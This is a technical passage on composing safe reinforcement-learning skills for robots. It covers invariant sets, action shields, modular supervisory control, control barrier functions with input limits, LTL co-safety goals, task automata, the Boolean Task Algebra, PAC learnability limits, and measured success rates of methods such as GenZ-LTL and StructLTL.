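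When a neural network has learned the safe set, the switching rules need a proof that the learned set is invariant, even if it is accurate and all its states are safe. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) compared several methods on an example with a known safe set. The learning-based methods found conservative approximations, which lie inside the true set, and their filters performed well in tests. But part of an invariant set may not be invariant. If the learned set includes a stretch of aisle but none of the places it leads to, a moving robot leaves the set at its next step.

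### Requirements that depend on the past

"Enter the cold room at most twice" is a safety property, because nothing can undo a third entry. Suppose two skills each satisfy it by entering twice to fetch two crates. If one runs after the other, the robot enters four times. The handoff may happen in the hall, where the second skill normally starts, so checking the robot's position at that point would not reveal the problem.

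Whether the robot may enter depends on how often it has already entered, so no set of positions can serve as the invariant set here. Adding the number of entries so far, *n*, to the state solves this. The hazard *h* is now all states with *n* = 3, and the requirement again has the form "never enter *h*", so both switching rules apply. The second skill's guarantee assumes *n* = 0, but the first skill ends at *n* = 2, which is outside the second skill's invariant set, so the rule forbids the switch. If each skill has a fixed maximum number of entries, any sequence of skills is safe as long as these maximums add up to at most two.

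The same repair works for every safety property that a finite automaton can recognise. The automaton reads the trace as the robot moves, the new state combines the robot's state with the automaton's, and the hazard is the set of states where the automaton has detected a violation. Some safety properties need unbounded memory. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), give the example of a factory buffer from which machines can never take more parts than they have put in. If the buffer has no size limit, the counter that tracks the number of parts in it has no limit either, but the induction still works.

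The robot must also have the count when it chooses its actions. A policy trained without the count behaves the same before the third entry as before the first, so either the skill must receive the count as an input or a filter must track it.

### Two different hazards

Now let *A* be a spill and *B* a forklift lane, both of which the robot must avoid. At a fork, *s*, the left branch leads to *A* and the right branch leads to *B*. The floor slopes, so the robot cannot stop at *s* and must turn left or right. A skill that always turns right never enters *A*, and a skill that always turns left never enters *B*, but no policy can avoid both hazards from *s*.

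Intersecting the two action filters leaves no action at *s*, but the mistake happens earlier, on a ramp, *t*, above the fork. The robot can only roll down the ramp, and it cannot control whether it ends up in a charging bay, *c*, or at *s*. The filter for *A* allows the robot to roll because it could still turn right at *s*, and the filter for *B* allows it because the robot could still turn left. But *t* is unsafe because the robot may end up at *s*. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that a shield excludes both forbidden states and states from which the robot cannot be sure of avoiding them. However, *t* is one of these states only when both hazards count as forbidden.

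The repair is a search backwards from the states without a permitted action:

1. Let *W* be the set of states from which the robot can avoid *A* and can also avoid *B*, though perhaps not with the same policy. In each state, keep the actions that both filters allow.
2. Remove from *W* every state with no remaining action.
3. Delete every action that may lead outside *W*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

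The robot can wait in a lobby, *u*, above the ramp or drive on to *t*. *W* starts as {*u*, *t*, *s*, *c*}. The first round removes *s* and deletes the action at *t*, because it may lead to *s*. The second round removes *t* and deletes the action that leads from *u* to *t*. The robot can still wait at *u*, so the procedure ends with *W* = {*u*, *c*}.

| State | Action | Possible next states | Filter for *A* | Filter for *B* | Repaired filter |
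|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby *u* | Wait | *u* | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Lobby *u* | Drive on | *t* | Allows | Allows | Forbids |
| Ramp *t* | Roll | *c* or *s* | Allows | Allows | Forbids |
| Fork *s* | Turn left | *A* | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |
| Fork *s* | Turn right | *B* | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
| Charging bay *c* | Wait | *c* | Allows | Allows | Allows |

The repaired filter is safe because every state in the final *W* has an allowed action, and every allowed action stays in *W*. If the original filters are as permissive as possible, the repair also removes no more than it has to. Let *V* be the set of states from which a single policy can avoid both hazards. *V* lies inside the initial *W*, and in every state of *V* some action leads only to states in *V*. Both original filters allow that action, because the robot can avoid each hazard from anywhere in *V*. As long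 as *W* contains *V*, the procedure never deletes these actions, so it never removes a state of *V*. If an original filter is stricter than necessary, the result is still safe but may exclude states the robot could have used.

The original filters need no repair exactly when every state of the initial *W* has an action that both filters allow. Such an action keeps the robot in the safe sets for both *A* and *B*, so it stays in their intersection. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) defines the composition of two strategies as the intersection of their allowed actions, but only for strategies it calls compatible.

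The search also needs a model of the environment, because two lists of allowed actions don't include where each action may lead. Alshiekh and colleagues consider needing such a model the main downside of shielding.

The search always ends when there are finitely many states and actions, but it may continue forever in a continuous space. Its goal is to find a controlled invariant set. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) states that a set is controlled invariant exactly when, from each of its states, some choice of control leads back into the set in one step. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) calls the search "outside-in" because it starts with a large region and shrinks it. The paper proves that its version, which works to a fixed precision, stops after finitely many steps. This version can fail to find any invariant set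 even though one exists, but only if no set is invariant with a certain margin to spare.

### Modular supervisory control

Control engineers studied the same problem for factories in the 1980s. The survey by Ramadge and Wonham covers their theory of supervisory control, including the modular version they published in 1988. The theory models a system as producing a string of events. A supervisor can disable some events, such as starting a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown. A specification is a set of permitted strings. It is prefix-closed if it contains every prefix of its strings, which makes it a requirement that something never happens. A prefix-closed specification is controllable if no uncontrollable event can extend a permitted string into one that is not permitted. A supervisor can enforce a nonempty prefix-closed specification exactly when the specification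 is controllable.

The intersection of two prefix-closed, controllable specifications is always controllable. If both specifications contain a string and an uncontrollable event can follow it, each also contains the longer string because each is controllable, so their intersection contains it too. Two supervisors that each enforce one of the specifications can therefore be combined by enabling only the events that both enable. This enforces both specifications without a backward search.

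This result differs from the fork, where intersecting the filters failed, because the supervisors here are allowed to disable every event. The system then stops, and a stopped system violates no prefix-closed specification. If the floor at *s* were level, one supervisor would disable the left turn, the other the right turn, and the robot would stand still between the two hazards. The result applies to robots that can always stop where they are, but not to a robot on a slope or an aeroplane in flight.

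Stopping is a problem when the system also has tasks to complete. In the theory, some strings are marked as completed tasks, and a supervisor is nonblocking if the system under its control can always go on to complete a task. Suppose the robot can deliver a parcel at the end of either branch, and one supervisor closes the left branch while the other closes the right. Each supervisor is nonblocking by itself, but together they keep the robot at the fork, so it can never deliver the parcel.

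Ramadge and Wonham show that the combined supervisor is nonblocking if and only if the two sets of completed strings are nonconflicting, meaning that any prefix they share is also a prefix of a completed string they share. At the fork, the two sets conflict because they share the route to *s* but no completed delivery. According to *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020), engineers can resolve a conflict by computing an additional supervisor, called a coordinator, that restricts the system no more than necessary.

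The survey's factory example also shows what engineers gain when the condition holds. Two machines put parts into a buffer and a third takes them out. The requirements prevent the buffer from overflowing, stop the third machine from taking parts out of an empty buffer, and set the order of repairs after breakdowns. A single supervisor for all of this has 96 states and 302 transitions. Separate supervisors are far simpler, and together they permit exactly the same behaviour. One of them, for example, prevents overflow by subtracting the number of machines at work from the number of free places and blocking new starts when the result is zero.

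### Control barrier functions and input limits

For robots that move continuously, engineers often build filters from control barrier functions (CBFs). A CBF *B* is at least zero in the safe states, the opposite of the sign convention used for barrier functions earlier. The filter allows only inputs *u*, such as velocities or forces, for which *B* changes at a rate of at least −γ*B*, where γ is a positive constant. Of these, it picks the one closest to the skill's proposed input. Then *B*(*t*) ≥ *B*(0)e^(−γ*t*), so if the robot starts in a safe state, *B* may shrink but never falls below zero.

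For many robots the condition is linear in the input, so each CBF gives an inequality *c* + *d*·*u* ≥ 0, where the number *c* and the vector *d* depend on the state. Several CBFs are compatible in a state if one input satisfies all their inequalities. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025) use an exact test for this in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*. The inequalities are compatible if and only if every choice of nonnegative weights that makes the weighted sum of the vectors *d* zero also makes the weighted sum of the numbers *c* nonnegative. Compatible inequalities must pass this test because multiplying each one by its weight and adding them cancels *u*, which leaves only the weighted sum of the numbers *c* on the left side.

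A robot moves along a line between walls at 0 and *L*, and its input is its velocity *u*. At position *x*, the two walls give the inequalities *u* + γ*x* ≥ 0 and −*u* + γ(*L* − *x*) ≥ 0. Adding them with equal weights cancels *u* and leaves γ*L* ≥ 0, which is always true, so the two CBFs are compatible everywhere. Cohen and colleagues extend this argument to upper and lower limits on several quantities at once, provided the inputs can steer each quantity independently. They tested their controller on a simulated quadrotor. However, their results assume that inputs can be arbitrarily large, which is not true of real motors.

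Suppose the robot can brake with force *u*₁ and push itself to the right with force *u*₂, each between −1 and 1. To avoid an obstacle ahead on the left, it needs *u*₁ + *u*₂ ≥ 1.5. To avoid one ahead on the right, it needs *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≥ 1.5. It can avoid the left obstacle by braking fully and pushing right, or the right obstacle by braking fully and pushing left. But adding the two inequalities shows that avoiding both requires *u*₁ ≥ 1.5, which exceeds the limit of 1. With stronger brakes, the same two CBFs would be compatible in this state.

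*SafeSpace* (2026) includes the limits in its definition of compatibility. It proves that, under some further assumptions, the filter keeps the robot in the combined safe set if every point in that set has a permitted input that satisfies all the inequalities. This condition corresponds to two action filters sharing an action in every state, and engineers still have to verify it for their own system. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) derives explicit inequalities for checking it in certain linear systems.

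### Learned policies with several filters

In traffic, each vehicle must avoid every other vehicle, so it faces many safety requirements at once. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, studied this with drones and simulated air taxis. For each pair of vehicles, they computed the largest set of states from which the two can avoid each other. They then simulated three air taxis that started inside all three pairwise safe sets. All three tried to avoid a collision but still came closer together than the safety distance.

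Such starting points form what the researchers call a "leaky corner", a region inside every pairwise safe set but outside the safe set for all the requirements together. It plays the same role as *t* and *s* in the fork example. The backward search could find these regions, but it would have to consider the joint state of all the vehicles, and the computation required grows too quickly with the number of vehicles. Choi and colleagues say that finding leaky corners without repeating the whole computation is an open problem.

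They do prove that a vehicle can avoid all its neighbours if it is in the pairwise safe set with each of them and at most one is close enough to endanger it in the worst case. The vehicle can coordinate with that neighbour while the others keep their distance whatever it does. The proof covers only one vehicle's point of view, and the neighbours' evasive manoeuvres may still conflict with one another.

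The training method builds on this result by penalising the policy when it approaches neighbours while more than one is within the range of possible conflict. A filter then corrects the policy's actions with respect to the most urgent neighbour only. *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (2025) likewise enforces the most urgent requirement and relaxes the others when they conflict. It also considers merging several neighbours into one larger virtual obstacle, which reduces the number of conflicts but may require an evasive manoeuvre that the vehicle cannot perform. Relaxing a requirement ensures that an action is always available, but that requirement is no longer guaranteed.

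Choi and colleagues compared their method with two others on simulated drones, after training with four drones. When tested with four drones, all three methods avoided nearly all close encounters. With eight drones, Choi's method had no close encounters in 25 episodes. Drones came too close in 9.1% of the recorded data with DG-PPO, which learns its barrier function without a model of the dynamics, and in 8.8% with a filter based on exponential CBFs. This comparison does not isolate the effect of handling conflicts, because DG-PPO had no such model, and the researchers note that earlier exponential-CBF designs did not account for input limits.

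The air taxis were harder to keep apart because they cannot fly slower than 60 knots, so they cannot stop to avoid a conflict. When eight taxis merged into one corridor, they came too close in 0.021% of the data with the full method, 0.042% without the penalty, and 0.055% when training used neither the filter nor the penalty. When 16 taxis flew through two crossing corridors, the corresponding figures were 0.056%, 0.129% and 0.058%. The full method shortened the average journey through the crossing to 661 seconds, from 987 with the policy trained without either, but it barely changed the rate of close encounters there. The rates are low, but none is zero, and the researchers state that their formal guarantee covers only pairs.

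Filters can interfere with the task even when they keep vehicles safe. In a test with three real drones, using a policy trained without the filter, the filter kept one drone away from the others at a shared waypoint, so that drone missed the waypoint and had to come back. The drones took 25.29 seconds to finish, compared with 12.95 seconds under the full method.

### Choosing between two safety requirements

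A disjunction of safety requirements poses a different problem because the robot has to keep to its choice. Let *A* now be a raw-meat store and *B* a bakery. To prevent contamination, the robot may work in either room but must never visit both, which is written G ¬*A* ∨ G ¬*B*. One skill never enters *A*, and another never enters *B*. A filter that allows every action that either skill's own filter permits would be wrong, because the robot could visit the bakery under the first skill and the meat store under the second.

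The controller can choose one skill at the start and keep it, or it can postpone the decision if it records which rooms the robot has visited. It may switch to the skill that avoids *B* if the robot has not yet been in *B* and the current state lies in that skill's invariant set. The same rule applies to *A*. If the controller switches only finitely often, the robot never enters the room that the last skill avoids, because it had not entered that room before the final switch and the invariant set keeps it out afterwards. If the controller keeps switching forever, it repeatedly confirms that the robot has visited neither room, so both requirements hold.

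When two manoeuvres avoid the same hazard, the robot does not need to remember its past. Passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right both satisfy "never hit the obstacle", so the ordinary switching rule applies. Far from the obstacle, the robot is in both invariant sets and may switch between manoeuvres. Closer in, it is in only one of the sets and has to continue with that set's manoeuvre. Averaging the two steering commands could send it straight into the obstacle.

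*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) addresses this situation for learned policies that propose several manoeuvres at once, each with its own probability. According to the paper, a controller may become overly cautious or switch abruptly when several candidates have similar scores. The proposed filter considers all the candidates in a single optimisation at every step. In 100 simulated parking scenarios, the vehicle reached its goal more often with this filter than with one applied only to the most likely manoeuvre, or one that filtered each manoeuvre separately and then picked the best. These results measure how often the vehicle reached its goal, so they do not show that the filter makes switching safe.

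Sometimes the robot cannot commit at the start to avoiding a particular room. Suppose a lift takes it to one of two floors, and it cannot influence which. One floor always leads to the meat store and the other to the bakery, and the robot cannot leave either room. Before it enters the lift, no skill can guarantee that it never visits the meat store, and none can guarantee that it never visits the bakery. Yet every possible trace satisfies the disjunction "never visits the meat store or never visits the bakery", because the robot only ever reaches one of the two rooms.

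## Combining goals that must eventually be reached

A controller can safely interrupt a skill that avoids a hazard, as long as the next skill's invariant set contains the current state. But if it interrupts a skill that must reach a goal, such as π_a while the robot is still in the aisle, the robot may never arrive at the shelf. Once the robot has arrived, F *a* holds whatever happens later. Such goals therefore combine well in sequence, provided that each skill finishes where the next one can start.

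### Formulas that a finite run can settle

F *a* is a co-safety property, since a finite prefix can show that it holds. This can be hard to see for longer formulas, so engineers often use a test based only on how the formula is written, such as the one Kupferman and Vardi described in 2001. A formula passes their test if "not" appears only directly before simple facts such as *a*, and if its only temporal operators are X, U and F. It may use "and" and "or" freely.

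Every formula that passes is a co-safety property. The proof finds a deciding prefix for any trace that satisfies the formula, starting from the formula's smallest parts:

- For a simple fact or its negation, the first state decides.
- For φ ∧ ψ, the longer of the two deciding prefixes works.
- For φ ∨ ψ, the prefix for whichever disjunct the trace satisfies is enough.
- For X φ, the prefix that decides φ from the second state onwards works once the first state is put in front.
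- For φ U ψ, ψ holds at some step *k* and φ holds at every step before it. These are finitely many requirements, and the longest of their deciding prefixes settles them all. F φ is the case in which nothing has to hold before step *k*.

The argument does not work for G φ, which imposes a requirement at every step, so there may be no longest prefix. Some formulas fail the test but are still co-safety properties. For example, F *a* ∧ (G *b* ∨ F ¬*b*) contains G, but the part in brackets is true of every trace, so the whole formula is equivalent to F *a*.

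Many learning systems instead use LTL on finite traces, which evaluates formulas on runs that end. The two logics agree on a formula that passes the test, since an infinite trace satisfies it exactly when one of its finite prefixes does. They differ on G. On a finite run, G ¬*h* means only that the robot has stayed out of the spill so far, and it may still enter under the next skill. If the robot can choose when to stop, any formula on finite traces becomes a co-safety requirement on the infinite trace, namely that some prefix satisfies it. F *a* ∧ G ¬*h* then becomes (¬*h*) U *a*, "reach the shelf without entering the spill first", which is called a reach-avoid task.

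### Splitting a task into skills

The instruction "reach the shelf, then the dock, and avoid the spill until then" corresponds to (¬*h*) U (*a* ∧ ((¬*h*) U *b*)). A finite automaton with four states can track it:

| Current machine state | Robot at *a* | Robot at *b* | Robot in *h* | Robot elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To shelf | To dock | To shelf | Failed | To shelf |
| To dock | To dock | Done | Failed | To dock |
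| Done | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The machine starts in "to shelf" and accepts the run when it reaches "done". Each move towards "done" is a reach-avoid task for one skill, which must reach its destination without entering the spill. The move from "to shelf" to "to dock" requires a skill that drives from the hall to the shelf, and the move from "to dock" to "done" requires one that drives from the shelf to the dock.

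GenZ-LTL, the method in *One Subgoal at a Time*, produces its tasks in a similar way. It searches the automaton for accepting paths. It treats labels that move the automaton along such a path as targets, and avoids labels that take it off every such path. A single neural network serves as all the skills because it takes the current target and the labels to avoid as inputs.

*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) uses SpectRL, a specification language with four constructs. A task can require the agent to achieve a condition, keep another condition true meanwhile, complete one task after another, or complete one of two tasks. Every SpectRL task translates into a graph without cycles, whose nodes are sets of environment states and whose edges are reach-avoid tasks. A run completes the task exactly when it follows a path from the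 start node to the final node.

This grammar has no "and" between tasks, so expressing F *a* ∧ F *b* requires listing both orders, shelf then dock or dock then shelf. Five goals can be reached in 120 orders, but an automaton that records which goals the robot has visited needs only 2⁵ = 32 states for the same requirement.

Neither the automaton nor the graph's list of tasks contains a map of the floor. If the robot goes through the one-way door to the dock too early, the automaton stays in "to shelf" even though the robot can no longer reach the shelf.

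### The sequence rule

Suppose that π₁ is certain to reach a target set *T*₁ from every state in *I*₁ without entering *h*, and that it stops on arrival. Suppose also that π₂ is certain to reach *T*₂ from every state in *I*₂ without entering *h*. If every state where π₁ can stop is in *I*₂, then running π₁ and then π₂ from any state in *I*₁ is certain to reach *T*₁ and then *T*₂ without entering *h*.

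To prove this, take any run from *I*₁. By its guarantee, π₁ stops after finitely many steps in a handoff state *s* in *T*₁, and has avoided *h* until then. In an MDP, what happens next depends only on the current state and the actions that follow, so the rest of the run is an ordinary run of π₂ from *s*. Since *s* is in *I*₂, this part reaches *T*₂ and avoids *h*, so the whole run does too. Repeating the argument extends the result to any finite chain of skills, as long as every handoff meets the condition. If the skills are only likely to succeed, their failure probabilities accumulate along the chain, which a later section covers.

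The proof holds only if the state includes everything relevant to the next skill. If π₁ drains the battery but the state records only the robot's position, the handoff check may pass even though π₂ cannot complete its journey. Adding the battery level to the state fixes the check, as adding the number of entries did for the cold room.

The condition applies to the states where π₁ stops, which may be only part of its target. Suppose the shelf has a front and a back, and a robot behind the shelf has no room to turn round. If π_a may stop on either side, the journey to the dock is not guaranteed. The engineer can fix this by working backwards from the last skill and replacing the target *T*₁ with *T*₁ ∩ *I*₂, which here is the front of the shelf. The engineer then has to train or verify π₁ again for the smaller target, and a policy that is certain to reach it may not exist.

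### Repairing handoffs from experience

DiRL (Jothimurugan et al., 2021) trains a policy for each edge of a SpectRL graph and looks for a good path with a search similar to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. Ambadkar and colleagues give an example, set in a nine-room building, of how the handoff between policies can fail. The middle region of the route overlaps a trap the agent cannot escape, so the agent can complete the first part of its task and then be unable to start the next.

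The AutoSpec system detects edges with low success rates and changes the specification. It can shrink a target to the part that successful runs reached, enlarge the region to avoid, add a waypoint, or add a detour through an existing node. It can also divide a start region into states that led to success and states that led to failure. The preceding skill must then aim for the states that led to success. This is the repair *T*₁ ∩ *I*₂, with *I*₂ estimated from samples.

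Each repair was tested in a room layout designed around the corresponding fault. When the goal region included a blocked room, shrinking the region raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. When the start region included states from which the goal was unreachable, dividing it raised the rate from 40% to 80%. In randomly generated layouts with 100 rooms, DiRL completed the task with an estimated probability of about 20% alone and about 60% with AutoSpec. The repairs depend on some runs succeeding. With LSTS, another learning method, several edges in a 100-room task had no successful runs, so AutoSpec could not repair them.

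Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every trace satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original. The proof concerns only the specifications, so it does not establish that the trained policy satisfies either one. Their evidence for the policies is a set of measured success rates, which they multiply along the best path to estimate success on the whole task. They cite CLAPS, a 2023 method by Žikelić and colleagues, as learning neural-network policies with formal guarantees for SpectRL specifications.

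### Two goals in either order

The goal F *a* ∧ F *b* is equivalent to F(*a* ∧ F *b*) ∨ F(*b* ∧ F *a*), so the robot can satisfy *a* and *b* in either order. On the one-door floor, π_b can start at the shelf, where π_a finishes, but π_a cannot start at the dock, where π_b finishes. The sequence rule therefore allows only π_a followed by π_b. On the two-door floor, neither skill can start where the other finishes, so the rule allows neither order.

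If every skill can start anywhere on the floor, every handoff meets the condition and any number of skills will work in any order. This is the case, for example, when all doors open both ways and each skill has learned the route from every position. Skills that use no information about the rest of the task can then complete it, although their route may be longer than necessary.

Otherwise, the dead ends have to be found. If moves are deterministic and there are finitely many positions, a backward search over pairs of a position and a set of outstanding goals does this:

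1. Mark every pair with no outstanding goals.
2. Mark every pair from which one move leads to a marked pair, removing a goal from the set when the robot reaches it.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes. The unmarked pairs are the dead ends.

On the one-door floor, the search marks (shelf, {*b*}), because the robot can still drive to the dock. It never marks (dock, {*a*}). While both goals are outstanding, going through the dock door therefore leads to a dead end, and an action filter can forbid it. With *n* goals, the search considers up to 2ⁿ sets for each position.

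A robot can avoid dead ends without finishing the task. For example, if it waits in the hall forever, it reaches neither goal. The controller still needs skills that make progress, such as π_a followed by π_b.

When moves have random outcomes, the best order may depend on what happens. Suppose a robot must visit a shelf and a dock, and a lift takes it at random to one of two floors. On one floor it can travel only from shelf to dock, and on the other only from dock to shelf. Neither order works on both floors, but a policy that chooses the order based on the floor always succeeds. A later section covers reaching several goals against an opponent.

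### One goal or another

A disjunction of goals is easier because F *a* ∨ F *b* means the same as F(*a* ∨ *b*). If π₁ guarantees F *a* from *I*₁ and π₂ guarantees F *b* from *I*₂, a controller can guarantee the disjunction from every state in *I*₁ ∪ *I*₂ by choosing a skill whose start set contains the current state and letting that skill finish.

The controller may also switch skills a finite number of times, as long as the robot is in the start set of the last skill chosen. That skill then reaches its goal, whatever the robot did before. This differs from "never visit the meat store or never visit the bakery", where the controller had to remember which rooms the robot had entered.

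When GenZ-LTL abandons a target at its time limit, it tries the best remaining one, so it can switch only a limited number of times. *One Subgoal at a Time* states that switching doesn't violate the avoidance requirements, because the agent also follows them during the failed attempt. Switching doesn't ensure that the new target is still reachable, however. According to the paper, the method may run out of targets on a task that has a solution, because pursuing targets greedily can miss it.

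A robot making a choice partway through a task has to take the rest of the task into account. Suppose it cannot return from the dock, and the instruction is "visit the shelf or the dock, then collect a parcel from the hall". Either choice completes the first part, but going to the dock prevents the robot from collecting the parcel.

### Goals that must hold in the same place

In the Boolean Task Algebra, "and" corresponds to F(*a* ∧ *b*), not to F *a* ∧ F *b*. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) defines a task by the rewards at a set of goal states that end the run. Its "or" takes the larger of two tasks' rewards at each goal, and its "and" takes the smaller, so a goal is desirable for the conjunction only if it is desirable for both tasks. Since the run ends at the first goal reached, the robot cannot visit *a* and then *b*.

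Ordinary value functions are not enough to combine goals that must eventually be reached. Suppose one nearby bench has a charger, another has a scale, and a packing station further away has both. A robot trained to find a charger learns the value of going to the first bench, and one trained to find a scale learns the value of going to the second. Neither value contains any information about the packing station, the only place that satisfies both requirements.

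Nangue Tasse and colleagues solve this with an extended value function, which stores a separate value for each goal the agent might aim for and heavily penalizes stopping at any other goal. In the table below, the reward is −0.1 for each step, 2 for a desired goal, and −0.1 for an undesired goal. The benches are three steps away and the packing station is ten.

| Goal aimed for | Charger task | Scale task | "And" (minimum) | "Or" (maximum) |
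|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench with charger | 1.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| Bench with scale | −0.4 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| Packing station | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The robot then aims for the goal with the highest combined value, which is the packing station for "and" and either bench for "or". The minimum has to be taken for each goal before the robot chooses one. With ordinary value functions, both tasks have a value of 1.7 at the start, so their minimum is also 1.7, even though no single goal is worth that much in both tasks.

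The researchers prove that the minimum and maximum give exactly the optimal extended value functions for the combined tasks, under these assumptions:

- All tasks share the same states, actions and transitions.
- Transitions are deterministic.
- Rewards differ between tasks only at the goal states, which end the run.

Tasks obey all the laws of Boolean algebra only if there are also only two possible rewards at the goals. Value functions can be composed exactly without this condition.

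The algebra's "or" matches the temporal formula, since F *a* ∨ F *b* equals F(*a* ∨ *b*), but its "not" differs from temporal negation. In the algebra, the negation of "reach the shelf" requires the robot to finish at some other goal, whereas ¬F *a* is G ¬*a*, which a robot can satisfy by waiting in the hall forever.

Each entry in the table takes one of two values, depending on whether the goal is desirable. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof use this to reduce what the agent has to learn to two extended value functions, one for a task in which every goal is desirable and one for a task in which none is. In the original scheme, the agent had to learn roughly log₂ *n* more functions for *n* goals.

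The exactness result fails when outcomes are random, even for "or". Suppose a lift takes the robot to the shelf or the dock with equal probability, and a slow corridor always leads to the shelf. For "reach the shelf or the dock", the lift is the better choice. But a robot aiming for only one of the two has a one-in-two chance of the large penalty if it takes the lift. The lift therefore has a low value for each goal, and the maximum of the two values is also low, so the combined policy takes the corridor.

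How much this matters in practice depends on how unpredictable the moves are. Nangue Tasse and colleagues relaxed the assumptions and report that policies stayed identical or very close to optimal. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested probabilities from 0 to 0.5 that a move goes in the wrong direction, in a grid of rooms with 16 goals. Both the original method and theirs stayed close to the optimum when slips were rare but fell below it as slips became more frequent, with the original method declining more sharply.

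Nangue Tasse and colleagues later developed Skill Machines (2024) to handle sequences. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe them as finite automata in which each state runs a skill composed with the algebra. The algebra thus handles conditions that must hold together, such as "a blue object that is also a box", and the automaton handles the order. Tasks in an office grid world included delivering coffee before collecting the mail. Learning extra base tasks did not improve success rates there.

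### What a learner can guarantee from finite experience

Co-safety goals suit reinforcement learning because an episode can end when the robot reaches the goal. The training program can then give the reward, and the controller can start the next skill. Failure is harder to observe because the robot might still reach the goal later, so evaluations set a time limit. *One Subgoal at a Time* reports separate rates for success, violation, and runs that ended in neither within the limit. Endless tasks, such as patrolling, cannot be scored as completed in any finite episode.

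Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) showed in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that the missing time limit also restricts what learning can guarantee. They used the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard, in which the user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After a finite number of samples, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

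Even F *a* fails this standard. In a warehouse version of their counterexample, the robot stands between two doors that usually jam, each opening with probability *p* per attempt. One door leads to the shelf and the other to a room with no exit, but the robot doesn't know which is which. The best policy keeps trying the correct door and eventually reaches the shelf with probability 1, however small *p* is, while a policy that keeps trying the wrong door never reaches it.

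Until a door opens during training, the robot can only guess which one is correct. The probability that at least one door opens in *N* attempts is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With a million attempts and *p* equal to one in a billion, this bound is about 0.1%. For any number of attempts, a small enough *p* makes the probability as close to zero as one likes.

Adding a deadline removes this problem. If the robot must reach the shelf within 1,000 steps and *p* is one in a billion, its probability of success is at most one in a million even if it chooses the correct door. Choosing the wrong door is therefore almost as good as following the best policy. When *p* is large enough for the choice to matter, the robot will probably learn which door is correct during training.

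Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "Reach the shelf within 1,000 steps" qualifies, but F *a* and G ¬*h* do not. The result concerns guarantees that must hold in every possible environment, so it does not rule out high success rates in a particular one or a proof based on a known model. Extra assumptions about the environment can also restore a guarantee. In the example, assuming that *p* is at least 1% would make it possible to calculate how long the robot should experiment.

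The sequence rule for combining skills is exact, but it requires skills that are certain to reach their goals. The theorem shows that training without a deadline or further assumptions cannot establish this certainty.

### Measured success on composed tasks

Pursuing one target at a time works very well in environments where the robot can generally travel freely between goals. *One Subgoal at a Time* tested GenZ-LTL on 16 tasks, half in a grid of letters and half in ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot drives between coloured zones. GenZ-LTL's average success rate was between 95% and 99% in each of four groups of tasks, while DeepLTL, which gives its policy a whole sequence of targets, achieved between 76% and 91%. GenZ-LTL violated the specification in about 1% of runs or fewer on average. Its training treats violations as a hard constraint, but the reported rates are measurements, not proved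 bounds.

In *Jaxolotl*, Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) tested what happens when an early choice affects later goals. They implemented six methods in one framework, usually trained each method ten times, and evaluated every trained policy on 512 episodes per task. In one environment, the agent must first enter one of two conveyor belts, which it cannot leave. Both belts pass the early targets in the required order, but only one ends at the final target.

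Whenever there was more than one target, GenZ-LTL and an earlier method, GCRL-LTL, succeeded in only 50% of episodes, the same rate as always choosing the same belt. GCRL-LTL selects a complete sequence of targets in advance, but the policy pursuing the first target receives only that target as input and can reach it on either belt. In terms of the sequence rule, the skill always reaches its goal but may end in the wrong handoff state. Methods that gave the policy the whole task generally kept high success rates, even with 32 targets.

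ZoneEnv-NM is a variant of the coloured-zone world where the green zones disappear permanently once the agent enters a purple one. If a task still requires a green zone, entering a purple one makes the task impossible to complete. The table compares success rates in the two versions. The versions use different tasks, so the drop for each method is only a rough guide.

| Method | Input to the policy | Standard ZoneEnv | ZoneEnv-NM |
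|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | Current target and things to avoid | 96–100% | 70.0% |
| GCRL-LTL | Current target | 93% | 66.9% |
| DeepLTL | Sequence of targets | 92% | 83.6% |
| StructLTL | Sequence of Boolean formulas | 95% | 92.7% |
| SemLTL | State of an automaton for the whole task | 83% | 67.5% |
| LTL2Action | Whole remaining formula | 43% | 44.2% |

GenZ-LTL's range in the standard version covers two ways of processing its observations. SemLTL did no better than the one-target methods in ZoneEnv-NM, even though its policy receives the whole task. Jackermeier and colleagues conclude that this information alone doesn't ensure foresight, because the policy must still learn to use it.

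*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026), which introduced StructLTL, reports that on the plain conjunction F purple ∧ F green, StructLTL succeeded in 95% of runs and DeepLTL in 90%, but GenZ-LTL in only 51%. Under the rule that purple removes green, the agent can succeed only by reaching green first, so GenZ-LTL's result is close to the 50% expected from choosing the order at random.

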